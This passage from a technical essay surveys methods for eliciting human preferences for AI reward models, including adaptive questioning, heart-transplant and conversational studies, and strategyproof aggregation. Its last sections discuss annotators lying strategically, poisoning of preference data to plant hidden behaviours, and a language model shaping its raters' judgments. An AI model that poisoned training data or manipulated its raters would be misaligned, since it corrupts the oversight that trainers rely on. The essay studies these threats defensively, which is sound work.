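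Coyne is mainly concerned with screening by agreement. Screening by self-consistency is easier to defend, because people can pass it whatever their opinions. It could still change the balance of opinion if people with one view fail more often. For example, if 25 of 50 annotators who are lenient about harm and 5 of 50 who are strict fail a check, removing them raises the strict share from 50% to 64%. Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence that lenient annotators are less consistent is weak, given how they measured consistency, but a team can easily check its own data for such a pattern before it removes anyone.

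A common reply to this objection is to give inconsistent annotators less weight, but this only partly works. If the 30 people who failed count half as much as the others, the strict share is still 56%. The distortion is smaller, and some of the information in their answers is kept. That information can be considerable, since participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study made their usual choice about 86% of the time even in the controversial cases.

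Repeating the question doesn't change the shares. A team could instead show annotators the two responses and their own conflicting answers, then ask which answer they stand by or whether the responses are about equally good. This is close to what Keeney did with Nair, and it takes little time if the team does it only for reversals. In the earlier example of 800 repeated comparisons, a reversal rate of 14% would mean 112 follow-up questions, or about 13 hours at seven minutes each. Annotators should be able to call a tie because some may otherwise defend their first answer just to look consistent.

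Follow-up questions correct only the comparisons that the team repeated and leave the other 29,200 in that example unchanged. What the team learns about its questions may therefore be more useful than the corrections. Boerstler and colleagues' participants were almost perfectly stable on some questions and unstable on others, so a reversal often reflects the question more than the person. The team can drop greetings if the reversals cluster there, or ask about attributes separately if they cluster on long responses with both strengths and weaknesses. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend letting annotators answer "unsure".

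## Choosing the next question from the answers so far

Keeney could not have written out all of Nair's questions in advance, because the second coin-toss question about retained earnings depended on Nair's answer to the first. Comparisons sent to annotators in a batch usually don't depend on their earlier answers. Choosing each question based on the previous answers can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, provided the earlier answers predict later ones well.

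### Cutting away the weights that don't fit

The annotator from the trade-off example gives accuracy a weight of 0.71 and brevity 0.29, and judges each response by the weighted sum of its scores on the two attributes, which range from 0 to 1. The analyst doesn't know the weights, so at first accuracy's weight could be anything from 0 to 1.

The analyst first asks the annotator to choose between two responses, one 0.4 more accurate and the other 0.4 briefer. Only someone who gives accuracy a weight above 0.5 would choose the more accurate one. The annotator chooses it, so the analyst discards every weight below 0.5 and next tests 0.75, the midpoint of the remaining range. The next question compares a response that is 0.2 more accurate with one that is 0.6 briefer, because someone with a weight of exactly 0.75 would be indifferent between them (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25 × 0.6).

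| Question | First response is more accurate by | Second response is briefer by | Weight at which they tie | Choice | Weights that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | First | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Second | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.625 | First | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.6875 | First | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

Four answers reduce the range to a sixteenth of its original width, and ten would reduce it to less than a thousandth. A badly chosen question does not narrow the range at all. After the first answer, for example, the analyst already knows that the annotator would prefer a response that is 0.6 more accurate to one that is 0.2 briefer, so asking the annotator to compare the two would add no information.

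With six attributes, the possible weights fill a five-dimensional region instead of a line, and each answer rules out part of it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) chooses each question so that the cut passes through the region's analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of its distances from all the boundaries. Before any answers, this point gives every attribute equal weight. The method then constructs two options that would tie under the central weights and that differ in the direction where the most uncertainty remains.

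Cutting the range of weights near its centre makes the questions harder as the estimate improves, because the two options come closer to a tie for the annotator. In the fourth question, the annotator's totals for the two responses differ by only 0.018, and people most often reverse themselves on close calls. A wrong answer there would leave weights from 0.625 to 0.6875. That range excludes the true weight, and no later answer could bring the true weight back.

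Analysts usually protect against wrong answers by allowing a tolerance. Suppose the analyst keeps any weight that scores the chosen response no more than 0.02 below the other. A wrong answer to the fourth question would then leave weights up to 0.7125, so 0.71 would still be in the range. The tolerance also makes the range shrink more slowly, so the analyst has to ask more questions.

### Asking only what the decision needs

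Often the aim is to make a good choice, and the exact weights don't matter. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that people can usually make the best decision without full knowledge of their preferences, and that information can be ignored when getting it takes more effort than it is worth.

Suppose that after the annotator's first answer, a team must pick one of three writing styles. A style's regret is how far it falls short of the best style for the annotator's true weight. Since that weight could be anything from 0.5 to 1, the team calculates each style's largest possible regret.

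| Style | Accuracy | Brevity | Total if accuracy's weight is 0.5 | Total if accuracy's weight is 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Short | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The minimax regret rule picks the style with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the thorough one. The same calculation can guide the next question. For each possible question, the team calculates the most regret that could remain after either answer, then asks the question with the lowest maximum. A question aimed at 0.75 might leave weights from 0.5 to 0.75, where the thorough style could still be 0.10 worse than the balanced one. The two styles tie at 0.625, so a question aimed there leaves no regret whatever the annotator answers. Two questions are then enough to choose a style, although the weight could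 still be anywhere from 0.625 to 1.

*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues) applies this rule to products or systems that must satisfy fixed constraints. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier) compares several procedures for choosing questions that reduce minimax regret quickly.

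Minimax regret does not account for how likely each weight is. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) instead start with probabilities estimated from the utility functions of similar people. The value of a question is then how much the analyst expects its answer to improve the final decision.

Suppose that after the first answer, every weight from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely. At the average weight of 0.75, the thorough style scores 0.775 and the balanced style 0.675. Asking whether the weight is above or below 0.75 has no value, because if it is higher, the thorough style is still best, and if it is lower, the average falls to 0.625, where the two styles tie. Asking whether the weight is above or below 0.625 has a one in four chance of showing that it is lower. The average would then be 0.5625, and switching to the balanced style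 would gain 0.05, so the value of this question is 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.0125.

Chajewska and colleagues prove that when a person's utilities for different outcomes are statistically independent, the most valuable cut always falls at a tie between two strategies, so only a limited number of questions need checking. They stop asking when the expected loss from deciding immediately falls below a chosen threshold. In the example, that expected loss is also 0.0125, much less than the worst case of 0.10, so a team willing to accept an expected loss of 0.02 would stop after one question.

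They tested the method on decisions about prenatal testing. Of the two tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome, the earlier and more accurate one carries a higher risk of miscarriage. Clinics had uniformly recommended testing to women over 35, although women differ in how they weigh these risks. The model had 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. Each question offered a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. After each answer, the method moved on to whichever outcome and odds mattered most for the decision, whereas a standard interview would keep adjusting the odds for the same outcome until the woman was indifferent.

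The data came from 51 pregnant women whose utility functions an earlier study had elicited. Chajewska and colleagues estimated the probabilities from four fifths of the women and tested the method on the rest. It needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser of two stopping thresholds, depending on the mother's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter one. The questions also tended to be easy to answer, because the odds were on average 0.21 from the point of indifference.

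With the looser threshold, the average loss was only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst was 0.28. A person with unusual preferences can get poor advice from a method that relies on what is typical in the population. The stored utility functions also supplied the answers, so the test left out the mistakes real women would make.

### What structure saves

All of these rules assume that preferences follow some formula. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without one, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Suppose an analyst knows only that people never object to more of a good thing, and wants to find the outcome with the highest total utility for two people. Consider the outcomes that do well on exactly half of the objectives and badly on the rest. None of them is at least as good as another on every objective, so approving of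 one implies nothing about the others. There are 20 such outcomes with six objectives and 184,756 with twenty. In the worst case, finding one that both people approve of takes an amount of information proportional to the number of these outcomes.

The minimum number of questions needed to estimate the weights in a weighted sum grows only in proportion to the number of attributes and the logarithm of the precision. The proof counts possible answers. If people can choose either option or call a tie, Q questions can distinguish at most 3^Q sets of weights. Estimating d weights to within ε requires distinguishing roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) sets. With six attributes and a precision of 0.05, that is 20^5, or 3.2 million, which takes about 14 questions if we ignore constant factors.

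This is the practical argument for the additive form, despite doubts about its accuracy. The proof for unstructured preferences uses an extreme case, and real people's preferences are surely more regular than that. Still, an analyst who assumes a weighted sum can get an answer in dozens of questions, but cannot represent any interaction between the attributes.

### Asking people what heart transplants should achieve

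Zilberstein and colleagues applied these ideas to the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. The organisation that runs US transplants had already used the analytic hierarchy process to consult the public about its new system of priority scores. Participants said which of two patient attributes, such as blood type or distance, was more important with all else equal, but the question did not give a range for either attribute. Zilberstein and colleagues raise a different objection, that participants had to help design the mechanism when they should have been saying what they wanted it to achieve.

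Their participants compared whole allocation systems by six results:

- the average number of life-years gained per donor heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
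- the average distance that hearts travel

In one comparison, the second system gained 0.7 more life-years per heart and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it performed 95 fewer transplants, and the rate for disadvantaged communities was 5.5 percentage points lower. Participants could choose either system or say the choice was too close to call.

The first of two phases asked up to 30 questions, each chosen to cut the set of possible weights near its analytic centre. This narrows the weights quickly but can stall before reaching a given precision. The second phase started from millions of hypothetical results and repeatedly had the participant sort a small sample through pairwise comparisons. The resulting order ruled out many of the other candidates without further questions. The expected number of questions in this phase has a guaranteed limit. In simulations with error-free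 answers, the combination needed fewer questions than either phase alone or minimax regret, while choosing questions at random had not reached the target precision after 250 questions.

The 26 people who finished came from academic communities, and 14 of them had doctorates. They answered 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Another 22 people quit after an average of 8.3 questions. The researchers excluded them, so the findings describe only the people willing to finish, just over half of those who started. People who found the trade-offs confusing or distasteful may well have been more likely to quit.

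Life-years gained received an average weight of 0.37 and waiting-list survival 0.28. The other four weights averaged between 0.04 and 0.12. Given the ranges in the study, these averages make one extra life-year per heart worth about 3.9 percentage points of waiting-list survival. Weights varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for waiting-list survival.

Each participant then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding those that participants had said were too close. The paper also reports 93.6%, also excluding these answers, but this figure counts a prediction as correct if the model scored the chosen system no more than 0.1 below the other. Pairs scored within 0.1 of each other therefore count as correct whichever system the person picks. The 93.6% shows that the model is rarely badly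 wrong, but 80.0% is the better guide to how well it predicts choices. The study didn't measure how often participants would have contradicted themselves, so it isn't clear how much better any model could have done.

The researchers tested whether language models could predict participants' answers better than the weighted sum. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. The language models were given these explanations and the earlier answers, and some versions were also given the fitted weights. The weighted sum predicted 82.3% of this group's answers, while the best language model, GPT-6 Luna with the weights, predicted 79.2%, or about four fewer answers out of 130. Without the weights, the language models predicted only 64.6% to 73.1%. The weighted sum had an advantage, because the earlier questions had been chosen to estimate its weights.

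Finally, the researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise the average participant's utility and simulated it on patient and donor records from April to December 2019.

| Policy | Life-years gained per heart | Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | Average miles | Elicited utility | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 4.53 | 58.8% | 610 | 0.308 | 66% |
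| Always choose the patient who gains most life-years | 10.21 | 60.8% | 745 | 0.430 | 92% |
| Trained on the elicited utility | 10.10 | 66.2% | 731 | 0.441 | 95% |
| Optimum with knowledge of future patients and donors | 10.06 | 67.3% | 322 | 0.466 | 100% |

The trained policy beat the current one on everything except distance. However, the simple rule of maximising life-years reached 92% without any elicitation, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the elicited weights. The percentages also depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every utility would leave all preferences unchanged but raise the current policy from 66% to 84% and the trained policy from 95% to 97%. Measuring how much of the gap between the current policy and the optimum each policy closes avoids this problem. The trained policy closes 84% of the gap and the simple rule closes 77%.

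More importantly, the elicited utility was both the training target and the measure of success. A high score shows that the optimisation worked, but not that participants would like the result. If they care about something outside the six attributes, or don't combine the attributes by adding, the score won't reflect it. A more independent test would be to show participants the projected results of all three feasible policies and ask which they prefer.

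### Elicitation by conversation

The heart-transplant study began with a fixed list of attributes, but a conversation can also look for attributes that nobody has listed. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for investors that does this. The system keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities after every answer. Its questions include choices between two portfolios, choices between two attributes, and questions about firm rules. A language model turns free-text answers into evidence about the weights and proposes new attributes.

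GUIDE picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about how the person would rank the portfolios. This resembles the value of information, but it also counts learning about the order of options the person would never choose. For some types of question, the expected gain is usually larger than the actual gain, so GUIDE also adjusts the scores, for example based on how much each type has recently reduced uncertainty.

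Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five invented investors, played by a language model with hidden weights, who chose among 75 portfolios. After one exchange, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. After five exchanges it was 0.038. A version limited to choices between pairs of portfolios started at 0.279, so the early lead came from other parts of the system, such as its use of a national survey of investors to guess a new user's preferences. For two of the investors, GUIDE's regret later rose again while the pairs-only version kept improving, because some later questions made an already good estimate worse. The hidden preferences were weighted sums, the form that GUIDE assumes. GUIDE can recover such preferences from a cooperative simulated client, but it has not yet been tested on people.

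In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a conversational system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, on people. It begins with a value the user names, such as respect. The system sorts examples of an AI agent's behaviour into clusters, shows the user a typical example from each, and asks whether the agent behaved respectfully and why. A language model then infers what the user may be basing the judgments on and suggests other things to consider. Users who change their minds can go back and explain the examples again.

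The system then selects the example with the most uncertain prediction. It measures uncertainty as 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of "respectful" and "disrespectful", so a 55–45 split scores 0.9 and a 90–10 split scores 0.2. The user explains that example, and the system adds the explanation to the others. The final reward model is a language model that uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour, rather than a set of weights.

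In the first study, 21 people defined respectful behaviour for an agent picking apples near its neighbours' orchards. The resulting reward models had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In the second, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the figures were 65% and 53%. With so few people, that gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. Both versions selected examples in the same way, so the gains came from the reflective dialogue rather than from better-chosen questions.

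Conversation was most useful where people disagreed. Participants in the first study used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. Small networks trained on 30 labels from one person reached 59%, and a network trained on everybody's labels reached 48%, about the same as guessing. People agreed more on the driving dilemmas, and both kinds of network reached 77% to 79%, well above the conversational system. But the networks needed 30 labels per person, while the conversations covered only six examples.

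### When reflection becomes steering

The system in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) suggests other features for users to consider. For example, if a user seems to care about whether the agent stays in its own orchard, the system suggests that they could also consider whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples. In interviews after the first study, several participants said such suggestions had changed their definition of respect, while another kept their original one.

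Participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, so the labels may reflect ideas that the system had given them. The version without reflection had to predict the same labels without the part of the conversation where those ideas came up. Some of the 9-point accuracy gain may therefore come from people adopting the system's suggestions. Collecting labels both before and after the conversation would help separate this effect from other causes of the gain.

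Keeney changed Nair's mind too, but with a table of what Nair's own ideal for training required. Suggesting a new consideration goes further. It can still help, since people often leave out attributes they care about, but it is reasonable to call it steering when the result depends on which suggestion a person happened to see.

A team could check this by showing half its users the suggestion about garbage and the other half the one about apples, then later showing everyone both. If the two groups end up with similar definitions, the suggestions mostly reminded people of things they already cared about. If each group keeps favouring the suggestion it saw first, the system's choice of which suggestion to show first has partly determined the users' definitions.

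In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately influence people to answer in the way the reward model assumes. Their participants compared clips of a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Most reward models for clips assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total. An alternative is that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning fewer points lost through poor decisions.

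Suppose the goal is ten moves away. In one clip, the vehicle makes three moves away from it and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The first clip has the higher total, but it leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal instead of seven. The vehicle can then finish with at most 36 points, compared with 40 after the second clip, so the first clip has a regret of 4 and the second has none.

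The researchers tried three interventions. Showing participants each clip's total or regret, or teaching them to calculate one of these, made their choices fit the corresponding model better. Changing the wording of the question helped only in some settings. Training in totals carried over to a new game, but training in regret had no significant effect there, perhaps because the calculation was tiring. Untrained participants' choices already fitted the regret model better than trained participants' choices fitted the model based on totals.

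A better fit also didn't guarantee a better reward model. Rewards learned from people trained to use regret produced near-optimal driving more often, but those learned from people trained to use totals did comparatively poorly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. They could check the results because they had taught participants the points system beforehand. Annotators judging advice or essays have no points system. If a team taught them to rate accuracy and clarity separately and add the ratings, their choices would fit a weighted sum very well. But the choices would no longer show whether, before the training, the annotators saw any merit in a clear explanation of a wrong answer. Training that explains the task is safer than training that supplies the formula the data are meant to test.

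### When earlier answers are a poor guide

Adaptive questions can also produce a wrong estimate even when nobody influences the person. Suppose the annotator decides after the fourth question that brevity matters more, and the weight on accuracy drops from 0.71 to 0.4. The analyst is now considering only weights between 0.6875 and 0.75, so every further question tests weights within that range. The annotator will keep choosing the briefer response, and the estimate will settle near 0.6875. Random questions would have exposed the change sooner.

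*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studied such failures with simulated people. It compared random questions with two kinds of active learning, in which the learning system chooses its own examples. One asked about the pair closest to its current dividing line between the two answers, and the other was Bayesian. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions about options with between 3 and 15 features.

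Both active methods did better than random questions as long as preferences stayed the same. When a person switched to entirely new weights partway through, the Bayesian method recovered within 20 questions with five features. With ten features, neither active method did better than random questions after the switch, and sometimes they did worse. Active learning would presumably catch up eventually, but people use it because they can ask only a few questions.

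Choosing questions carefully also helped less when the learning system used the wrong formula. The system fitted a weighted sum even though some of the simulated people followed if-then rules, let one feature change the importance of another, or relied on features that the researchers hid from the system. The advantage shrank as the person's real method got further from a weighted sum. This may be because a question that efficiently separates two sets of weights may not be informative about somebody who doesn't use weights.

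The effect of random error depended on its source. If simulated people had fixed weights but made mistakes on close calls, the Bayesian method remained better than random questions even with a lot of noise. If their weights varied from question to question, active learning had almost no advantage. Keswani and colleagues chose these conditions because studies of moral judgment suggest that they occur in real people, but the simulations can't show how common or severe they are. A weighted sum predicted the answers of the real heart-transplant participants fairly well.

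An easy safeguard is to mix some random questions and a few repeats in with the chosen ones. Random questions test the fitted weights on pairs the method would not have selected, and repeats show whether the person has changed their mind.

### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

The heart-transplant study and the conversational systems were meant to learn one person's preferences at a time, and none of them trained a language model. Christiano and colleagues' early experiments are closer to ordinary reward learning, though they used simulated robots and games. They trained several reward models on the same data and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. The results were mixed, so they don't support a general claim that active selection improves reward models.

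The method is harder to apply to a large network. A network with billions of parameters has no small region of weights to cut, and disagreement between networks is only a rough substitute for the width of such a region. Networks may also disagree because two responses are almost equally good. Asking about such a pair uses an annotator's time on a question they might answer differently next week. When the answers come from many annotators, networks may disagree about a pair because the annotators do, and more answers won't resolve the disagreement.

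Active selection would be easier with a reward model that combines a few attribute scores and learns only their weights from people's choices. The methods used for six heart-transplant outcomes would then apply almost unchanged. Each person would still need more than four and a half hours to make 40 comparisons of long responses at seven minutes each. Starting from the weights of earlier annotators, as Chajewska and colleagues did with earlier patients, might shorten this considerably. To find out whether active selection helped, a team would need to collect an equal number of random comparisons from similar annotators, train a model on each set, and test both models on a third, randomly chosen set.

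## Why coherent feedback can still be manipulated

Repeated questions and cycle tests show whether a person's answers agree with one another. They don't show whether the person meant the answers or had good grounds for them, so these checks can miss three problems. In strategic misreporting, an annotator answers against their own view to influence the final model. In data poisoning, an outsider inserts false preference data to change what the trained model does. A language model can also shape the judgments of the people who rate it, so that even sincere answers reward the wrong behaviour.

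| Problem | Does the rater believe the answer? | What repeats and cycle tests can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic misreporting | No | Liars who contradict themselves |
| Data poisoning | There may be no rater to ask | Random tampering, if the comparisons overlap enough |
| Influence by the model | Yes | Very little, because a convinced person gives the same answer again |

### Answering from a false utility function

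A consistency check tests whether some utility function fits a set of answers. A careful liar can pass it by picking a false utility function and answering every question as someone who really had it would. So if the questions are only about preferences, consistency checks cannot distinguish the liar from an honest person with unusual tastes, however many questions the team asks.

Suppose five annotators judge responses by accuracy and brevity, and their true weights for accuracy are 0.50, 0.56, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.70. The team averages the weights it infers from their choices and uses the result to pick a writing style. As in the earlier example, the thorough style wins if the weight for accuracy is above 0.625, and the balanced style wins if it is lower. The annotator whose true weight is 0.70 prefers the thorough style and answers as if that weight were 0.95.

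| What the annotators report | Mean | Style chosen by the mean | Median | Style chosen by the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.596 | Balanced | 0.60 | Balanced |
| The annotator at 0.70 reports 0.95 | 0.646 | Thorough | 0.60 | Balanced |
| The annotator at 0.56 takes a bribe and reports 0.95 | 0.674 | Thorough | 0.62 | Balanced |

Someone who puts a weight of 0.95 on accuracy gives up a point of it only for at least 19 points of brevity. This preference is extreme, but because it is a weighted sum, it never produces a cycle, and the liar can give the same answers next week. The lie moves the mean weight far enough to change the style but leaves the median unchanged. Even the bribed annotator moves the median by only 0.02.

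Ordinary reward models don't average stated weights, but annotators can also gain by lying to them, because Bradley-Terry fitting with unrestricted scores ranks responses by their Borda scores. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the order B, A, C, and two rank them A, B, C. Across all pairwise votes, B wins 8, A wins 7 and C wins none. If the two who favour A pretend to like C better than B, A still has 7 votes but B drops to 6, so A comes first even though all five submitted rankings are coherent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this incentive and concludes that annotators become strategic once they understand how a team combines their answers.

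Filtering annotators for self-consistency can favour those who exaggerate over those who answer honestly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study reward models fitted to everyone's pooled choices. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the model will face the same mix of questions as in training. Under these assumptions, they prove that the model has the same average effect as picking a random annotator for each question and copying that person's choice. Someone who honestly favours A 70% of the time therefore gains by choosing A every time. An honest annotator would match their own earlier answer on 58% of repeats (0.7² + 0.3²), while the exaggerator would match on all of them.

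### How hard is it to lie consistently?

The argument assumes a liar careful enough to stay consistent, which is harder for some lies than others. Always choosing the more accurate response is easy, but pretending to have particular weights for six attributes is much harder, because the liar has to work out what those weights imply for every pair. If the team also asks for ratings, swing judgments and exact trade-offs, those answers have to match too. Asking in different formats should therefore catch more liars than repeating the same question, although a determined liar can use software to do the arithmetic.

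Failing a consistency check doesn't prove that someone lied, however, since many of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants contradicted themselves without a motive to deceive. Perfect consistency isn't good evidence of lying either, because some people have firm views.

Groups of liars are easier to notice because their lies have to agree. If two annotators independently agreed on each comparison 73% of the time, about the rate among Ouyang and colleagues' annotators, they would agree on at least 48 of 50 shared comparisons only about 3 times in 100,000. Forty annotators form 780 pairs, so even one such match would be surprising. But agreement isn't independent across comparisons, since people with the same training or politics also answer alike. An unusual match is therefore a reason to look at what the two annotators agree on, and some colluders will avoid such a match by coordinating only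 on the comparisons that matter to them.

Crude tampering often makes feedback incoherent, but less often than one might expect. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, in that order, and somebody reverses one of the three pairwise answers. Reversing A against C creates a cycle, but reversing either of the others produces a different coherent ranking, so a cycle test catches only one of the three possible reversals. Reversing all three answers produces the ranking C, B, A, which is as coherent as the original. Repeating questions catches random changes more reliably, provided the tampering affects the two answers to a question differently.

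### What it costs to make honesty pay

A team that can't detect dishonest feedback can try to remove the incentive to give it. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they prefer by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reward learning can meet this standard.

The theory assumes that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A dishonest annotator in this theory picks false weights and answers as someone with those weights would, so consistency checks miss the lie. Annotators care about how the final model behaves and aren't paid for honesty. The team training the model wants to maximize the annotators' average utility.

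In one of the paper's examples, the first annotator cares only about one feature, which we can call detail, and the second cares only about another, warmth. One style scores 0.5 on both features, and the other scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both annotators answer honestly, the first style wins with a total utility of 1 to the second's 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the first style's total falls to 0.5 and the second style wins. The first annotator's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can bring average utility close to zero by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

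Preventing manipulation completely can greatly reduce the annotators' average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of annotators, or 2.5% with 40 annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under that theorem, a deterministic voting rule that can select at least three different outcomes is strategyproof only if one voter always gets their way. If that voter slightly prefers an option that is almost worthless to everyone else over one that everyone values highly, the rule must choose the first option, which benefits one person instead of k.

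This is a worst case, and the researchers avoid it by adding an assumption. The model must be able to raise or lower each feature, on average, independently of the others. Their method then has three steps:

1. It fits separate weights to each annotator's answers, with a margin of error.
2. It takes the median weight for each feature across annotators.
3. It chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

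If the team knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. In practice, estimation errors can change the direction of a median, so a small incentive to lie remains. This incentive is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The factor κ is large when the comparisons provide little information about some features. Halving this bound requires four times as many comparisons from each annotator.

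When annotators are honest, the shortfall from the best possible average utility has two parts. The first shrinks like √(d/k) as the number of annotators, k, increases. The second grows like k√(d/n), where n is the number of questions each annotator answers, so if k doubles, n must quadruple to keep the second part constant. The method therefore works better with a panel whose members each answer many questions than with a large crowd whose members each answer a few.

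The assumption that a model can set each feature independently is strong. Maximizing detail usually makes a response longer, for example, so a model can't set detail and brevity independently. When features are independent, the best model depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, so the method becomes a majority vote on whether to raise or lower each feature, which ignores how strongly people feel. If 60 of 100 annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 give it +5, the mean is 1.4 and the median is −1. The median rule lowers the feature although raising it would increase average utility, and recruiting more annotators with the same mix of views wouldn't help. The paper's proof that the method approaches the highest average utility assumes that the median converges to the mean, which requires opinions to be spread fairly symmetrically.

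Wojtowicz and colleagues find a similar trade-off in a different way. They prove that a team can make honesty the best strategy by settling each comparison with a separate vote that counts only which side people prefer, so that exaggerating gains nothing. But this can sacrifice a lot of welfare when a few people care a great deal about something that most people mildly oppose. They also applied one such rule to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. The rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, because that extreme pattern of preferences didn't arise.

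Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary reward learning from pooled choices becomes strategyproof as random variation in people's choices disappears. This is consistent with the example in which two annotators pretended to prefer C to B, because the result assumes that the finished model keeps choosing between two options with probabilities that depend on their scores. Under that assumption, the lie would make the model choose C over B more often, which the annotators don't want. If training instead pushes the model towards the single highest-scoring response, they lose nothing they care about by moving B down.

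Payment is another way to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that reward sincere answers even when nobody can check them against the truth. In the Bayesian truth serum, for example, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims for a rule that gives honest workers more influence or pay over time than those who misreport. These schemes depend on people caring about the reward. Someone who wants to steer the model may willingly give up a bonus, especially if an outsider is paying them.

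Rewarding consistency can also reward annotators who lie consistently. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring annotators by their self-consistency and tying pay to the result. They find that pay that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal contract faster than a bonus for passing a threshold. But their model is about laziness, so the scheme penalises annotators who choose at random and would still pay a consistent liar in full. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan treat effort and truthfulness as separate choices, which is closer to what a team has to deal with.

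### Finding poisoned comparisons before training

Someone who controls a small part of the training data can teach a model a harmful habit while leaving the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment on direct preference optimisation in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, the equivalent of 150 comparisons in a dataset of 30,000, was enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

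Consistency checks are of limited use on a downloaded dataset. The team using it can't question the people who supposedly compared the responses, and many datasets have too few responses per prompt for a cycle test. Researchers have therefore looked for statistical signs that a comparison doesn't belong in the dataset.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports how well detectors identified poisoned comparisons between AI-generated images. The detectors treated a pair as suspicious if the winning image's reward score was unusually low or was low relative to the loser's. They rated a poisoned pair as more suspicious than a clean one 66 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the better detector caught only 8.6% of the poisoned ones.

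At those rates, screening the 30,000 comparisons would catch about 13 of the 150 poisoned pairs and wrongly flag almost 1,500 clean ones. A reviewer would have to read more than a hundred flagged pairs, on average, to find each poisoned one. This is only a rough illustration, because the 0.5% poisoning rate comes from language models and the detection rates come from image models. The tests also come from a paper about an attack built to be hard to notice, and clumsier tampering should be easier to find.

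Training methods designed to tolerate bad labels don't fully prevent manipulation. *The Alignment Illusion* points out that most of them assume random mistakes, which partly cancel out. An attacker's changes all push in the same direction, so a method that reduces the effect of each one may still leave the model with the preference the attacker intended.

Detection is easier when the team knows which bias to look for. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training comparison affects a reward model's performance on a small, trusted set. If the trusted set contains only choices that don't favour length for its own sake, comparisons that worsen performance on it are suspect. The paper uses this method to look for biases towards longer and more flattering responses. However, someone has to build the trusted set, and the method can reveal only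 the biases they thought to exclude from it.

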